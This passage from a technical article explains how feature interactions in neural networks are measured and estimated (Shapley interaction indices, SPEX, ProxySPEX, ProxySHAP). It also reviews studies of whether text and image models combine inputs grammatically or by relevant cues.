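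Baniecki and colleagues regard the direction as useful information. However, the second difference of x₁ and x₂ is the same in both directions, so the 3 and 6 show how Integrated Gradients divides credit between the two features, not that one acts on the other. How credit is divided can still matter in practice. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) studied changes to loan applications that would alter a model's decision. In a German credit dataset, dividing each Harsanyi interaction according to how it builds up along the path, instead of equally, changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases.

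### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist for single-feature attributions, based on choices such as the value function, the baseline and the path. A report of an interaction needs more, because the index and the treatment of larger groups also affect the number. Another researcher could reproduce it from the following:

- the network, the input and the features, including how the text or image was divided
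- the output and its scale, such as the log-odds of one class
- the baseline value, or the distribution that replacements come from
- the index, any limit on group size, and whether the number covers one direction or both
- the contexts used, with the sampling error if they are only a sample
- any change to the network, such as replacing ReLU, and the rule for selecting which pairs to report

For the running example, that might be: "The Shapley interaction index of 'not' and 'good' in 'not very good' is −2.75 in log-odds of a positive review, computed exactly over both contexts, with masked words replaced by the padding vector."

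Repeating the measurement with a second baseline and a second index also helps. The interaction of "not" and "good" stays negative under any weighting of contexts and on any scale that preserves the order of the outputs. But a different baseline could change every output except the one for the full phrase, so checking whether the interaction is still negative with that baseline requires a new measurement.

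## How can interactions be estimated in inputs with hundreds of features?

The Shapley interaction index depends on the network's output for every masked version of the input, so computing it exactly for n features takes 2ⁿ calls to the network. At 10 milliseconds per call, 20 features take about three hours (a million calls) and 30 features take about four months (a billion calls). For larger inputs, researchers have to estimate the index from a small sample of masked inputs, and the most efficient methods rely on assumptions about which interactions exist.

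### Sampling one pair at a time

The index of a single pair is easy to estimate by averaging its second differences over random contexts, each of which requires four model calls. The 100 contexts in the earlier example take 400 calls and give a standard error of 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 40,000 calls.

Neither figure depends on n, so this works for one pair in a very long input. Estimating every pair is difficult because there are so many. An image cut into 256 patches has 32,640 pairs, which at 400 calls each takes about 13 million calls, or 36 hours at 10 milliseconds per call.

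### Reusing each output for every pair

The output on each masked input can be used to estimate the interaction of every pair of features. In the index of i and j, the output v(T) appears exactly once, with a plus sign if T contains both features or neither, and a minus sign if it contains only one. Its weight is the weight the index gives to the context, T without i and j. We can therefore estimate the index by drawing masked inputs at random, multiplying each output by its sign and weight, dividing by the probability of drawing that input, and averaging the results. The SHAP-IQ estimator does this for groups of any size.

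Suppose we draw masked versions of "not very good" by first picking how many words to keep, from 0 to 3, and then picking the words. We draw "very good" with probability 1/12, and it contributes −3 × (1/2) / (1/12) = −18 to the estimate for "not" and "good". We draw the full phrase with probability 1/4, and it contributes −0.5 × (1/2) / (1/4) = −1. The average over all draws is the correct value, −2.75, but the standard deviation is 6.0. A second difference for this pair is either −2.5 or −3, so its standard deviation is only 0.25. Reuse would need about 580 calls to match the precision of one second difference, which takes four calls.

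A second difference is more precise because it cancels whatever its four outputs have in common. If we added 10 to every output, the second differences would stay the same, but the standard deviation of the reuse estimate would rise from 6 to 47. Thies and colleagues note that the variance grows with the square of the outputs.

Reusing model calls across pairs still helps when there are many pairs. According to the variance formula in Thies and colleagues' paper, if no output exceeds 1 in absolute value, about 54,000 calls are enough to bring the standard error to 0.1 or less for each of the 32,640 pairs of patches. If outputs can reach 5, it takes 25 times as many calls, about 1.3 million.

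About half of this variance bound comes from two masked inputs for each pair, the one with only i and j kept and the one with only i and j masked. With 256 patches, we would draw the input with only i and j kept once in 8.4 million draws on average, and reuse would then multiply its output by about 33,000. Most estimates therefore miss this input, and the few that include it are far off. The problem is worse for larger groups because there are more of them, and we would draw the input with only three given patches kept once in 710 million draws.

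### Regression

KernelSHAP-IQ uses least squares, with weights designed for interactions, to fit a surrogate that has a coefficient for every feature and every pair (or larger group). Regression avoids the problem of large outputs because the surrogate's offset accounts for whatever all the outputs share. It can also recover the coefficients exactly. For "not very good", the surrogate has seven coefficients (one offset, three words and three pairs), so any seven of the eight outputs would determine them all if there were no three-word interaction. The actual values do include a three-word interaction, which this surrogate has no term for, so fitting every output except the one for the full phrase would give a prediction of 0 for that phrase instead of −0.5.

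A regression that includes every pair of features has 32,897 coefficients for an input of 256 patches, and it needs at least that many masked inputs. Kang and colleagues ran regressions with all pairs for inputs of up to 63 features, but with all groups of three only up to 31 features and with all groups of four only up to 15. A 100-word review has 75 million groups of five words, so a method that looks for groups of this size can't list them all.

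### SPEX

SPEX avoids such lists by describing v with its Fourier coefficients, one for each group of features T:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S)

The sum runs over all sets S of kept features, and |S∩T| is the number of features that S and T share. F(T) is an average of all the outputs, with a minus sign on each output whose masked input keeps an odd number of the features in T. If T is empty, F(T) is the plain average.

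| Group | F | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3125 | – |
| not | 0.9375 | 50.3% |
| good | −0.5625 | 18.1% |
| very | −0.1875 | 2.0% |
| not, good | −0.6875 | 27.1% |
| very, good | 0.1875 | 2.0% |
| not, very | −0.0625 | 0.2% |
| not, very, good | 0.0625 | 0.2% |

The squares of the coefficients, excluding the empty group's, add up to the variance of the outputs. A surrogate that keeps only the three largest of these coefficients has an R² of 0.955. The coefficients also convert easily to other measures. Multiplying F for a pair by 4 gives its Banzhaf interaction index, which is −2.75 for "not" and "good". The Shapley index also includes the coefficients of larger groups that contain the pair and have an even number of features.

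Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier representation because it is robust to noise. A Fourier coefficient averages the errors in the outputs, whereas these errors accumulate in the Harsanyi interaction of a large group.

SPEX chooses its masked inputs so that it can find the large coefficients from a few outputs. It starts with eight random sets that each contain about half of the features. Each of the 256 possible combinations of these sets gives one masked input, which keeps the features that belong to an odd number of the sets in the combination. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and each coefficient of v contributes to exactly one of them.

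The same method works on a small scale with a single set, "not" and "good". This set gives two masked inputs, the empty one with an output of 0 and "not good" with an output of −1. Half the sum of these outputs is −0.5, which equals the sum of the four coefficients whose groups share an even number of words with the set (0.3125 − 0.1875 − 0.6875 + 0.0625). Half the first output minus half the second is 0.5, which equals the sum of the other four coefficients.

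When only a few coefficients are large, many of the 256 sums contain just one large coefficient. Flipping a feature in every masked input, so that it is masked where it was kept and kept where it was masked, changes the sign of every coefficient whose group contains that feature. SPEX uses this to find the large coefficient's group. If the sum changes sign, the feature is in the group.

Flipping one feature at a time would take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 features. SPEX instead flips a set of features at once, and a change of sign means that the group contains an odd number of the flipped features. It takes these sets from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, and needs only 55 sets for 1,000 features. The small coefficients in a sum can make some of the signs wrong, like noise on a transmitted message. At the usual setting, the decoder is guaranteed to recover the group if its size plus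 the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it can identify a group of three features despite two wrong signs.

SPEX then subtracts the coefficient from the sums it contributed to and repeats the search, because the subtraction may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum. It uses three independent choices of the eight random sets, because two groups that share a sum under one choice are likely to be in different sums under another.

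SPEX calls the network about C · 2ᵇ · t · log₂ n times for an input with n features, where C = 3 is the number of independent choices, b = 8 is the number of random sets in each, and t = 5 is the decoder's limit. Kang and colleagues needed 31,488 calls for inputs of 93 to 215 features and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 features. Doubling the number of features adds only about 3,840 calls. Sampling every pair in a 1,000-word review separately would take 200 million calls. For inputs of up to 14 features, running the network on every masked input takes fewer calls than SPEX.

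For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX found an average of only 82 coefficients. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail when the interactions are not sparse, meaning that many coefficients are of similar size. Sparsity also depends on how interactions are defined. A function that outputs 1 when ten features are all present and 0 otherwise has one nonzero Harsanyi interaction but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size. More than a third of these coefficients are for groups of more than five features, which is beyond the decoder's limit.

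### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX needs fewer model calls because it also assumes that large Fourier coefficients tend to be nested. To measure this, Butler and colleagues took the groups of features with the largest coefficients and counted how often removing one feature from a group left another group that was also among the largest. In "not very good", the four largest coefficients belong to "not", "good", the two together and the empty group, so the rate is 100%. On 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the rate was consistently above 80%.

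They ran SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9 and measured this on the surrogates it found, so the result may not hold for inputs on which SPEX does badly. Nesting also does not mean that the smaller groups have effects of their own. For example, if the output is 1 only when three features are all present, the Harsanyi interaction of every pair is zero, but all eight Fourier coefficients have the same size and are perfectly nested.

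Nesting matters because it suits decision trees. A decision tree makes predictions by splitting the masked inputs on one feature at a time, and the usual way to build one is to choose the split that reduces the error most at each step. For "not very good", the best first split is on "not", and the best split within each branch is on "good". Each of the four leaves predicts the average output of the inputs that reach it:

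| | "good" masked | "good" kept |
|---|---|---|
| "not" masked | 0 | 2.5 |
| "not" kept | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The second difference of these predictions is −0.75 − (−0.5) − 2.5 + 0 = −2.75, so the tree captures the interaction between "not" and "good" even though we didn't specify the pair.

ProxySPEX fits hundreds or thousands of such trees by gradient boosting, in which each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients by combining the coefficients of the two branches at each split. For each group of features, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients goes to that group, and half the difference goes to the same group with the splitting feature added. In the example, this recovers the four largest coefficients exactly. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients and can refit them to the network's outputs. Butler and colleagues found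 that about 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.

In the ProxySPEX paper's tests, the method needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX for the same faithfulness. It saved less time than that, running about three times faster for a small sentiment model and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The saving matters more when calls are slow. In another experiment, the features were 96 attention heads of a language model, and each call tested the model on 120 exam questions with some of the heads switched off. At 1.7 seconds per call, the 5,000 calls took about two and a half hours. SPEX's usual number of calls for 96 features would have taken about 15 hours.

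The method fails when interactions are not nested. With exclusive-or, neither feature alone changes the average output, so no first split reduces the error and the trees find the pair only by luck. Butler and colleagues simulated a harder case, with Fourier coefficients for ten random groups of five features and none for any smaller group. Boosted trees fitted these functions poorly, although each had only ten coefficients. SPEX should be better suited to such functions because its decoder doesn't depend on nesting.

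### ProxySHAP

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in 2026, also fits boosted trees but corrects for their errors. It uses the linearity of interaction indices:

index of the network = index of the trees + index of (network − trees)

The first part is exact and quick to compute. Suppose a leaf predicts c, and reaching it requires particular states, kept or masked, for i, j and some other features. For the Shapley interaction index of i and j, the paper's general formula then reduces to a contribution of

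± c · a! · b! / (a + b + 1)!

where a and b are the numbers of other features that must be kept and masked. The sign is plus if i and j must be in the same state and minus if they must be in opposite states. A leaf that predicts 2 when "good", "acting" and "plot" are kept and "not" is masked contributes 2 × 1/6 = 0.33 to the pair "good" and "acting". Adding up the contributions of all leaves gives the index of the pair.

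For each pair, this takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. ProxySPEX instead extracts Fourier coefficients, and a tree of depth d can have up to 4ᵈ of them, or 65,536 at a depth of 8. Thies and colleagues measured speedups of 2 to more than 10,000 times over Fourier extraction, except for some very shallow trees.

ProxySHAP estimates the second part by applying the SHAP-IQ estimator to the residuals, which are the network's outputs minus the trees' predictions. This works better than applying it to the outputs because residuals are usually smaller. The example tree doesn't use "very", so its index for "very" and "good" is 0 instead of 0.75. Its residuals are at most 0.5 in absolute value, while the outputs reach 3. For this pair, SHAP-IQ has a standard deviation per draw of 6.6 on the outputs and 1.1 on the residuals, so 100 draws on the residuals would estimate the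 missing 0.75 with a standard error of 0.11.

The correction can also make an estimate worse. The tree already has the right index for "not" and "good", so correcting that pair only adds noise, with a standard error of 0.13 after 100 draws. The noise increases with the size of the group, since the masked inputs that matter most for larger groups are even rarer in the sample. Thies and colleagues prove a variance bound that grows with n² for groups of three and with n for pairs, so going from 30 to 100 features multiplies the bound by about 11 for groups of three and about 3 for pairs.

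They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of masked inputs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹ for groups of up to k features. In their tests on tabular data, the correction could still improve Shapley indices for pairs with up to 90 features if there were enough masked inputs. With more than 30 features, it made the estimates for groups of three worse, even with large samples.

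### How accurate is ProxySHAP?

Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 54 datasets of tables, text, images and molecules, usually with 30 examples from each. They measured relative mean squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true values. They report that ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ estimated pairwise interactions more accurately on some datasets of 33 to 36 features when it had enough masked inputs.

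However, the results for long inputs provide little evidence about deep networks. Measuring an error requires the true index, which Thies and colleagues computed from all masked inputs only for up to 25 features. In every dataset with more than 90 features, including the three with over 1,000, the model being explained was itself a collection of boosted trees. Trees are good at imitating other trees, and Thies and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favored ProxySHAP. They also point out that ProxySHAP did well on neural networks and on synthetic functions of 70 and 90 features.

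The largest test on a neural network used CLIP, with about 60 to 72 image patches and words as features. The true indices are unknown in this case, so Thies and colleagues measured how the match between image and text changed as they added or removed the features that each method ranked highest. ProxySHAP without the correction did better than ProxySPEX and the regression method originally used for this task. With the correction, ProxySHAP took about ten times as long and did no better.

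The comparison with ProxySPEX also depends on settings. All methods used the same default trees, although ProxySPEX normally tunes its own. ProxySPEX discarded the smallest Fourier coefficients, and when Thies and colleagues kept more of them, its estimates moved closer to ProxySHAP's, so much of the difference seems to come from discarding them.

### Which method to use

| Task | Method | Calls |
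|---|---|---|
| Any interaction, up to about 15 features | Run every masked input | Up to about 33,000 |
| A few chosen pairs, any length | Sample each pair | About 400 per pair |
| All pairs, up to about 30 features | ProxySHAP with the correction | Thousands |
| All pairs, about 30 to 40 features | KernelSHAP-IQ | Many more than the number of pairs |
| Strong interactions, 30 to over 1,000 features, mostly nested | ProxySHAP without the correction, or ProxySPEX | Thousands to tens of thousands |
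| Strong interactions, up to about 2,000 features, few but perhaps not nested | SPEX | About 20,000 to 43,000 |

Thies and colleagues ran their comparisons with the Python package shapiq, which includes SHAP-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX. Users set the maximum group size, and according to shapiq's documentation, a higher maximum makes explanations harder to interpret.

SPEX and ProxySPEX need extra care when used to estimate a Shapley index. Both methods mostly use inputs with about half of the features masked, which suits the Banzhaf index. The Shapley index also depends on contexts with far more or far fewer features masked, and for those the result depends on how well the surrogate extrapolates. ProxySHAP avoids this problem by default because it samples all context sizes equally often.

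If interactions are neither few nor nested, none of these shortcuts works. The outputs for a few thousand masked inputs can't determine 32,640 unrelated pair effects, whatever the algorithm. A low R² on new masked inputs can be a sign of this problem, and the strongest interactions in the surrogate may then not be the strongest in the network. One can instead use larger features, such as sentences instead of words, though this misses the interactions inside them. One can also sample pairs at random and report only their average strength, which requires far fewer calls because it doesn't identify which pairs are strong.

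## What do interactions show about models that process text?

If a language model combines words as the language does, interactions should be stronger between words that belong together, such as a modifier and the word it modifies or the parts of a fixed expression like "green hand", than between other words. But words that belong together also tend to be close together, so a model that merely combined neighbouring words more strongly than distant ones would seem to have learned some grammar. An analyst who measures only interactions between neighbouring words could get the same impression from almost any model.

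### Interaction trees

The method that Zhang and colleagues illustrated with "green hand" turns a model's interactions into a tree that can be compared with a grammatical analysis of the sentence. Each word starts as a separate unit. At each step, the method scores every pair of neighbouring units and merges the highest-scoring pair into a single player, which is then kept or masked as a whole. To score a pair, the method divides the absolute value of the pair's interaction by the sum of the absolute values of that interaction, each unit's interaction with its neighbour on the other side, and each unit's Shapley value.

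In "not very good", the pair "very" and "good" scores 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.33 + 1.08) = 0.31, and the pair "not" and "very" scores 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 + 1.92 + 0.33) = 0.08. The tree therefore joins "very" to "good" and then adds "not", which matches the grammar of the phrase. In this example, the tree is grammatical because only neighbours can merge. The strongest interaction, −2.75, is between "not" and "good", which aren't neighbours. If they could merge, they would score 0.41 by the formula the paper uses for words further apart, and would merge first.

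Zhang and colleagues checked how often real models break the restriction, using film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. Over the first five merges, a pair of non-neighbours outscored the chosen pair in at most 3% of cases for BERT, compared with up to 16% for ELMo and 19% for an LSTM, both older recurrent networks that read words one at a time. The comparison slightly favours neighbours because the formula for non-neighbours divides by four neighbouring interactions instead of two.

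They also tested the method on 2,048 logical formulas, each a two-level combination of ANDs and ORs over 11 variables. The trees recovered 98% of the true groups, compared with 61% for trees that merge neighbours by the absolute size of their pairwise interaction. Because the method merges only neighbours, it could recover this many groups only if nearly all of them consisted of neighbouring variables. The test therefore doesn't show how many groups the method would miss when related variables are not neighbours.

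Zhang and colleagues compared the models' trees with grammatical trees from an automatic parser. They trained five networks on SST-2 and five on CoLA, a dataset of sentences linguists have marked acceptable or unacceptable. The F1 score in the table combines the share of phrases in the model's tree that appear in the parser's tree with the share of phrases in the parser's tree that appear in the model's.

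| Tree | F1, CoLA | F1, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.1 | 17.7 |
| ELMo | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Convolutional network | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| LSTM | 12.7 | 29.1 |
| Transformer | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Random merges | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Merging from left to right | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| Merging from right to left | 60.5 | 47.4 |

Trees built by merging words from right to left, without using any model, match the parses far better than any of the networks' trees, because English phrases usually extend to the right. Most of the networks' trees match the parses about as well as random merges do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interactions are "not quite related to the syntactic structure", and the table supports this conclusion.

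BERT's results suggest that how closely the trees follow syntax depends on the task. On CoLA, where the output depends on grammar, BERT's trees match the parses twice as well as random trees do, and they usually combine noun phrases first and add the subject almost last. On SST-2, they match the parses barely better than random trees do. The output there is a sentiment score, which depends mainly on words that carry or reverse an opinion, and the first merges usually produce phrases with a clear positive or negative attitude. In "a wildly inconsistent emotional experience", for example, the interaction with "inconsistent" makes the contribution of "emotional" negative.

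### Keeping positive and negative effects apart

A tree records which words merge, but the total interaction within a phrase can be small because strong positive and negative effects cancel. *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that avoids this cancellation. It splits a group of words into coalitions, computes each coalition's Shapley value as a single player with the rest of the group masked, and adds up these values. The positive effects, B_max, are the highest total over all splits minus the total for single words. The negative effects, B_min, are the lowest total minus the same amount. The overall strength T is B_max − B_min.

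If the group is the phrase "not very good", a coalition's value is the change in output from keeping only the coalition's words.

| Split | Total |
|---|---|
| not / very / good | −0.5 + 0 + 2 = 1.5 |
| not / very good | −0.5 + 3 = 2.5 |
| not very / good | −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 |
| not very good | −0.5 |

Grouping "very good" gives B_max = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, and grouping the whole phrase gives B_min = −0.5 − 1.5 = −2, so T is 3. Comparing only the whole phrase with its single words would give −2 and leave out the positive interaction between "very" and "good".

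This method also considers only coalitions of consecutive words, on the grounds that words further apart interact much less. If it allowed "not" and "good" to form a coalition without "very", the lowest total would be −1 and T would be 3.5.

There are 2ᵐ⁻¹ ways to split a group of m words into consecutive coalitions. To avoid trying them all, the method learns the probability that each pair of neighbouring words belongs in the same coalition, adjusting these probabilities to maximize or minimize the expected total. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three sets of 10,000 simple functions built from multiplication, from AND and OR, or from powers. It grouped at least 99.9% of the operations correctly, but a simpler method that merges variables with a positive pairwise interaction got at least 99.6% right. The test therefore confirms that the search works but doesn't show that the more complicated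 measure is needed.

On real models, they compared estimates of T with the exact values for sentences of fewer than 12 words and judged the estimates accurate enough after 100 rounds of optimisation. With more than 1,000 samples, repeated estimates differed by less than 10% of their average size.

In examples from BERT, the coalitions often matched whole clauses or noun phrases and broke at commas and conjunctions. Zhang and colleagues say this fits human knowledge of syntax. But any split into runs of consecutive words will contain some real phrases, and they show only selected examples, without comparing them to random splits. The F1 scores from the tree study, which three of the same researchers co-wrote, are better evidence, and for BERT on the same dataset they are evidence against this claim.

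### Languages with a known grammar

When interactions don't match the grammar, either the model doesn't use the grammar or the method fails to detect that it does. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) separated these possibilities in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* by training small networks on artificial languages until the networks distinguished valid from invalid strings with 100% accuracy. Such a network must have learned the rule or something very close to it, so a good method should detect it.

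In the first language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random, so only one pair matters. All pairs are eligible, whatever their distance. The researchers ranked each symbol's interactions with the others and recorded the correct partner's rank, from 0 for the weakest interaction to 1 for the strongest. Random interactions score about 0.5.

The Shapley interaction index scored 0.70 when a vector of zeros replaced the masked symbols and 1.00 when the replacements came from real strings. This makes sense, because the network was not trained on zero vectors and its output for them may be meaningless. With real replacements, the second difference reflects the rule. If the string starts with "aa" and the replacements are "bb", the outputs are 1 for "aa" and "bb" and 0 for the two mixed pairs, so the second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Other methods were more sensitive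 to the choice of replacements. Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 with replacements from valid strings and 0.31 with replacements from invalid ones, while Archipelago scored 0.24 with valid strings and 1.00 with invalid ones.

The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, so partners can be far apart. The best replacement for a bracket was the same bracket of the other type, such as "[" for "(". Changing only one partner breaks the match, and changing both restores it. For a string with two pairs of brackets, a network that outputs 1 for valid strings and 0 for invalid ones gives partners a Shapley interaction index of 4/3 and every other pair 1/3. On the trained network, the index scored perfectly with this replacement.

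Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the same methods to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, after training it on CoLA. They used sentences of up to 14 words and took each word's partner to be its grammatical parent, the word it depends on according to a parser. Group ablation in the table below is the change in output when both words are masked.

| Method | Brackets, zero vector | Brackets, other type | CoLA, zero vector | CoLA, padding token |
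|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Shapley | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The zero vector worked badly for brackets but gave the Shapley indices their best results on English. Success on an artificial language therefore doesn't reliably show which settings suit a real one. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the "Attribution Generalisation problem".

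The CoLA scores are well above 0.5, but they don't establish that RoBERTa combines words by grammar, because a word's parent is often right beside it. In an 11-word sentence, ranking the other words only by closeness would give a neighbouring parent a score of 0.9 or 1. The scores therefore need to be compared with those from a ranking by distance, as well as with chance.

Group ablation also fails to separate interactions from the words' individual effects. In an additive model, the method would rank a word's possible partners by how much each matters individually. If parents such as verbs matter more than the words that depend on them, group ablation would score above 0.5 without any interaction. Its score on CoLA fell to 0.49 when words drawn from a large collection of books replaced the masked ones.

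### Syntax and idioms at equal distances

In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) controlled for distance by comparing only pairs of words that were equally far apart. They studied BERT, which learned to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, and GPT-2, which learned to predict the next word from the text before it. Both models are from 2018–2019, but most current language models are trained in the same basic way as GPT-2. The researchers used Wikipedia text in samples of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).

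Their measure uses the probabilities that the model gives to every possible token at one position. If p is the list of these probabilities for the complete text, the interaction of tokens i and j is

‖p − p(without i) − p(without j) + p(without both)‖ / ‖p‖

where ‖p‖ is the length of p as a vector. They call this the Shapley-Taylor index, but it is a second difference in a single context, the complete text, to which the Shapley-Taylor index gives the least weight. The measure also has no sign, so it can't distinguish cooperation from conflict.

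Distance was the dominant factor in how strongly tokens interacted. In both models, interactions weakened steadily as the two tokens moved apart and as they moved away from the predicted position. Singhvi and colleagues infer from the second trend that the models treat distant text as an unordered collection of words. But distant words usually have less effect individually too, and the measure doesn't compare the interaction with those separate effects, so a weak interaction far from the predicted position may only mean that the words there have little effect.

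To study grammar, they counted the links between two words in a parse. In "the keys to the cabinet are", "cabinet" and "are" are adjacent but three links apart, while "keys" and "are" are four positions apart but directly linked. They then correlated the number of links with the interaction, separately for each combination of distance between the tokens and distance to the predicted position.

Every statistically significant correlation was negative, so among pairs of words equally far apart in the text, those closer in the parse interacted more. If grammar made no difference, chance results would have been positive about as often as negative. These correlations are better evidence of grammatical interactions than the CoLA scores. They were stronger in BERT than in GPT-2, especially for tokens far apart. Comparing one masked model with one autoregressive model can't show that the training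 task caused this difference, and the two also learned from different texts.

BERT and GPT-2 differed in a similar way on fixed expressions such as "break a leg", whose meaning doesn't follow from the separate words. An automatic tagger marked these expressions. In BERT, tokens within an expression interacted more strongly than the average pair at the same distance, most clearly when the model was predicting a nearby token. In GPT-2, they did so only when the two tokens were further apart and further from the predicted token.

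Pieces of the same word are an exception. Although closely related, they interacted less than other neighbouring tokens in a multilingual relative of BERT, in English, German and Turkish. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that a missing piece is easy to infer from context. This explains the weak interaction only if the piece can be inferred from the rest of the sentence. If it could be inferred only from the other piece, masking either one would change the model's output little but masking both would change it a lot, which is a strong interaction.

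The distance problem also affects structural probes, which predict grammatical links from a model's internal vectors. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that these probes are more likely to link words that are close together, though they still find real links far more accurately than simple baselines. *StructLens* (2026), which builds trees from internal vectors, used shuffled text as a control. The middle layers connected nearby tokens more strongly in natural text, and shuffling reduced this pattern, so the tree-building method doesn't fully explain it. Shuffled text would also be a suitable control for interaction trees.

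### Do current models use the same combinations?

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared open models from BERT to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, both released in 2025. They gave two models the same prompt, taken from financial text or Wikipedia, and computed AND and OR interactions for the same next token. An interaction counts as shared if both models have it with the same sign. They report that models often share interactions, and that more advanced models share more of them.

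Shared interactions involved fewer words than the others. Some of this would happen by chance, because ten words form 45 pairs but 252 groups of five. If two models each picked ten pairs and ten groups of five at random, they would share about 2.2 pairs but only 0.4 groups of five on average. The count of interactions also includes single-word effects, which aren't interactions in the sense used here.

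The shared effects also cancelled each other less. Lou and colleagues measure this by dividing the absolute value of the effects' sum by the sum of their absolute values, and they say interactions with a low ratio resemble noise. But the AND interactions of "not very good" have a ratio of 0.5 / 6.5 = 0.08, and nearly all of the cancellation comes from "not" reversing "good", as it should. A low ratio can therefore be a sign that a model has handled a negation correctly.

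### Are correct answers based on relevant words?

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons, and *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) looked for this in legal judgments. The study tested two general 14-billion-parameter models, based on Qwen and DeepSeek, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B and BAI-Law-13B. For each of five tasks, it used 100 cases with ten phrases each. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers marked the phrases as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases included those describing a different person's actions.

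An AND interaction counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. The strength of an OR interaction is divided equally among its phrases, and only the relevant phrases' share counts as reliable. By this measure, more than half of the interaction strength behind seemingly correct judgments was unreliable.

In one case, Andy bites Charlie, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. Both legal models correctly judged that Andy had committed assault or intentional injury, but only 41.5% of the effects in SaulLM and 44.5% of those in BAI-Law were reliable. In SaulLM, "with a shovel" alone raised the score for assault by 0.93, and "death" alone lowered it by 1.04.

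Four of the ten phrases were relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden. Evenly spread effects would therefore be 40% reliable for single phrases, 31% for AND interactions between pairs and 17% for those among groups of three. Compared with these baselines, SaulLM's percentages show little preference for the relevant phrases, which strengthens the paper's concern.

But the measure can also count sound reasoning as unreliable. With the other phrases masked, Andy's attack could easily have caused the "death", and a careful reader might doubt that assault was the right charge. Suppose "death" alone lowers the score by 1, and adding "with a shovel" restores it because Bob is now clearly responsible. The effects are −1 for "death" and +1 for the two phrases together. They cancel in the full case, as they should, but the measure counts both as unreliable. The study found that more than 60% of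 the interaction effects cancelled, so this problem could matter a great deal.

Changing the case itself avoids the problem. In another example, two men rob Andy, who is a judge, and SaulLM gives the judgment "robbery". When the researchers changed Andy's occupation to volunteer or programmer, the judgment changed to "not mentioned", but it stayed the same for lawyer and policeman. The victim's occupation should not affect the judgment, so this is direct evidence, though from only one case, that SaulLM relied on an irrelevant phrase.

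## What do interactions show about models that process images?

Image patches have no grammar to compare interactions with, so researchers have mostly studied how the interaction between two patches depends on how much of the rest of the image is visible. Deng and colleagues found in 2021 that two patches interact strongly when almost none or almost all of the other patches are visible, and weakly when about half are. They call this the representation bottleneck and interpret it as a limit on what networks can learn.

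### Strong at the ends, weak in the middle

Deng and colleagues measured interactions in several versions of three older image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, trained on photographs from the CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet collections. From each collection, they took 50 correctly classified images and sampled 200 pairs of patches per image. They paired only patches within two patches of each other because networks usually combine neighbouring patches more strongly.

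They estimated I⁽ᵐ⁾, the mean second difference in contexts of m other patches, for 13 values of m, using 100 random contexts per estimate. They then averaged the absolute values over pairs and images, and divided by the average over all context sizes. This relative strength shows at which context sizes a network's interactions are strongest, but not how strong they are overall.

The relative interaction strength was usually high when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the other patches were visible, and low near 50%. Small networks trained on two tabular datasets, with 12 and 10 features, showed a similar pattern. Deng and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in five vision transformers and four text models, including BERT.

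The 2021 study also claims that the profile differs between networks and people. People recognize little from a few scattered patches and learn little from the last few added, so they should gain most from the patches in between. The study illustrates this with a picture of a horse but didn't test people.

The comparison also confuses a patch's contribution with an interaction, which is a change in that contribution. Let A(m) be the average output when m patches are visible. Averaged over all pairs, I⁽ᵐ⁾ equals

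A(m + 2) − 2A(m + 1) + A(m)

The average interaction measures how sharply the curve of A bends. If a person's recognition rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly at the end as patches are added, the curve bends upwards and then downwards. It doesn't bend at its steepest point, so the average interaction there is about zero. The relative strength could still be large there, because it uses the absolute value for each pair. But interactions can be weak in the middle even if the person learns the most from patches added there.

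### The proposed cause

Deng and colleagues explain the profile with a theorem about training. Each training step changes the network's parameters in proportion to the gradient of its output, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each parameter. The output is a weighted sum of interactions at different context sizes, so each step is a sum of parts, one for each pair and context size.

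I⁽ᵐ⁾ averages over C(n − 2, m) contexts, and its gradient is the average of that many gradients. The theorem assumes that these gradients are independent, average zero and have the same variance at every context size. Most of them then cancel when there are many contexts. The typical size of the part for context size m is proportional to

F⁽ᵐ⁾ = (n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1)) · 1/√C(n − 2, m)

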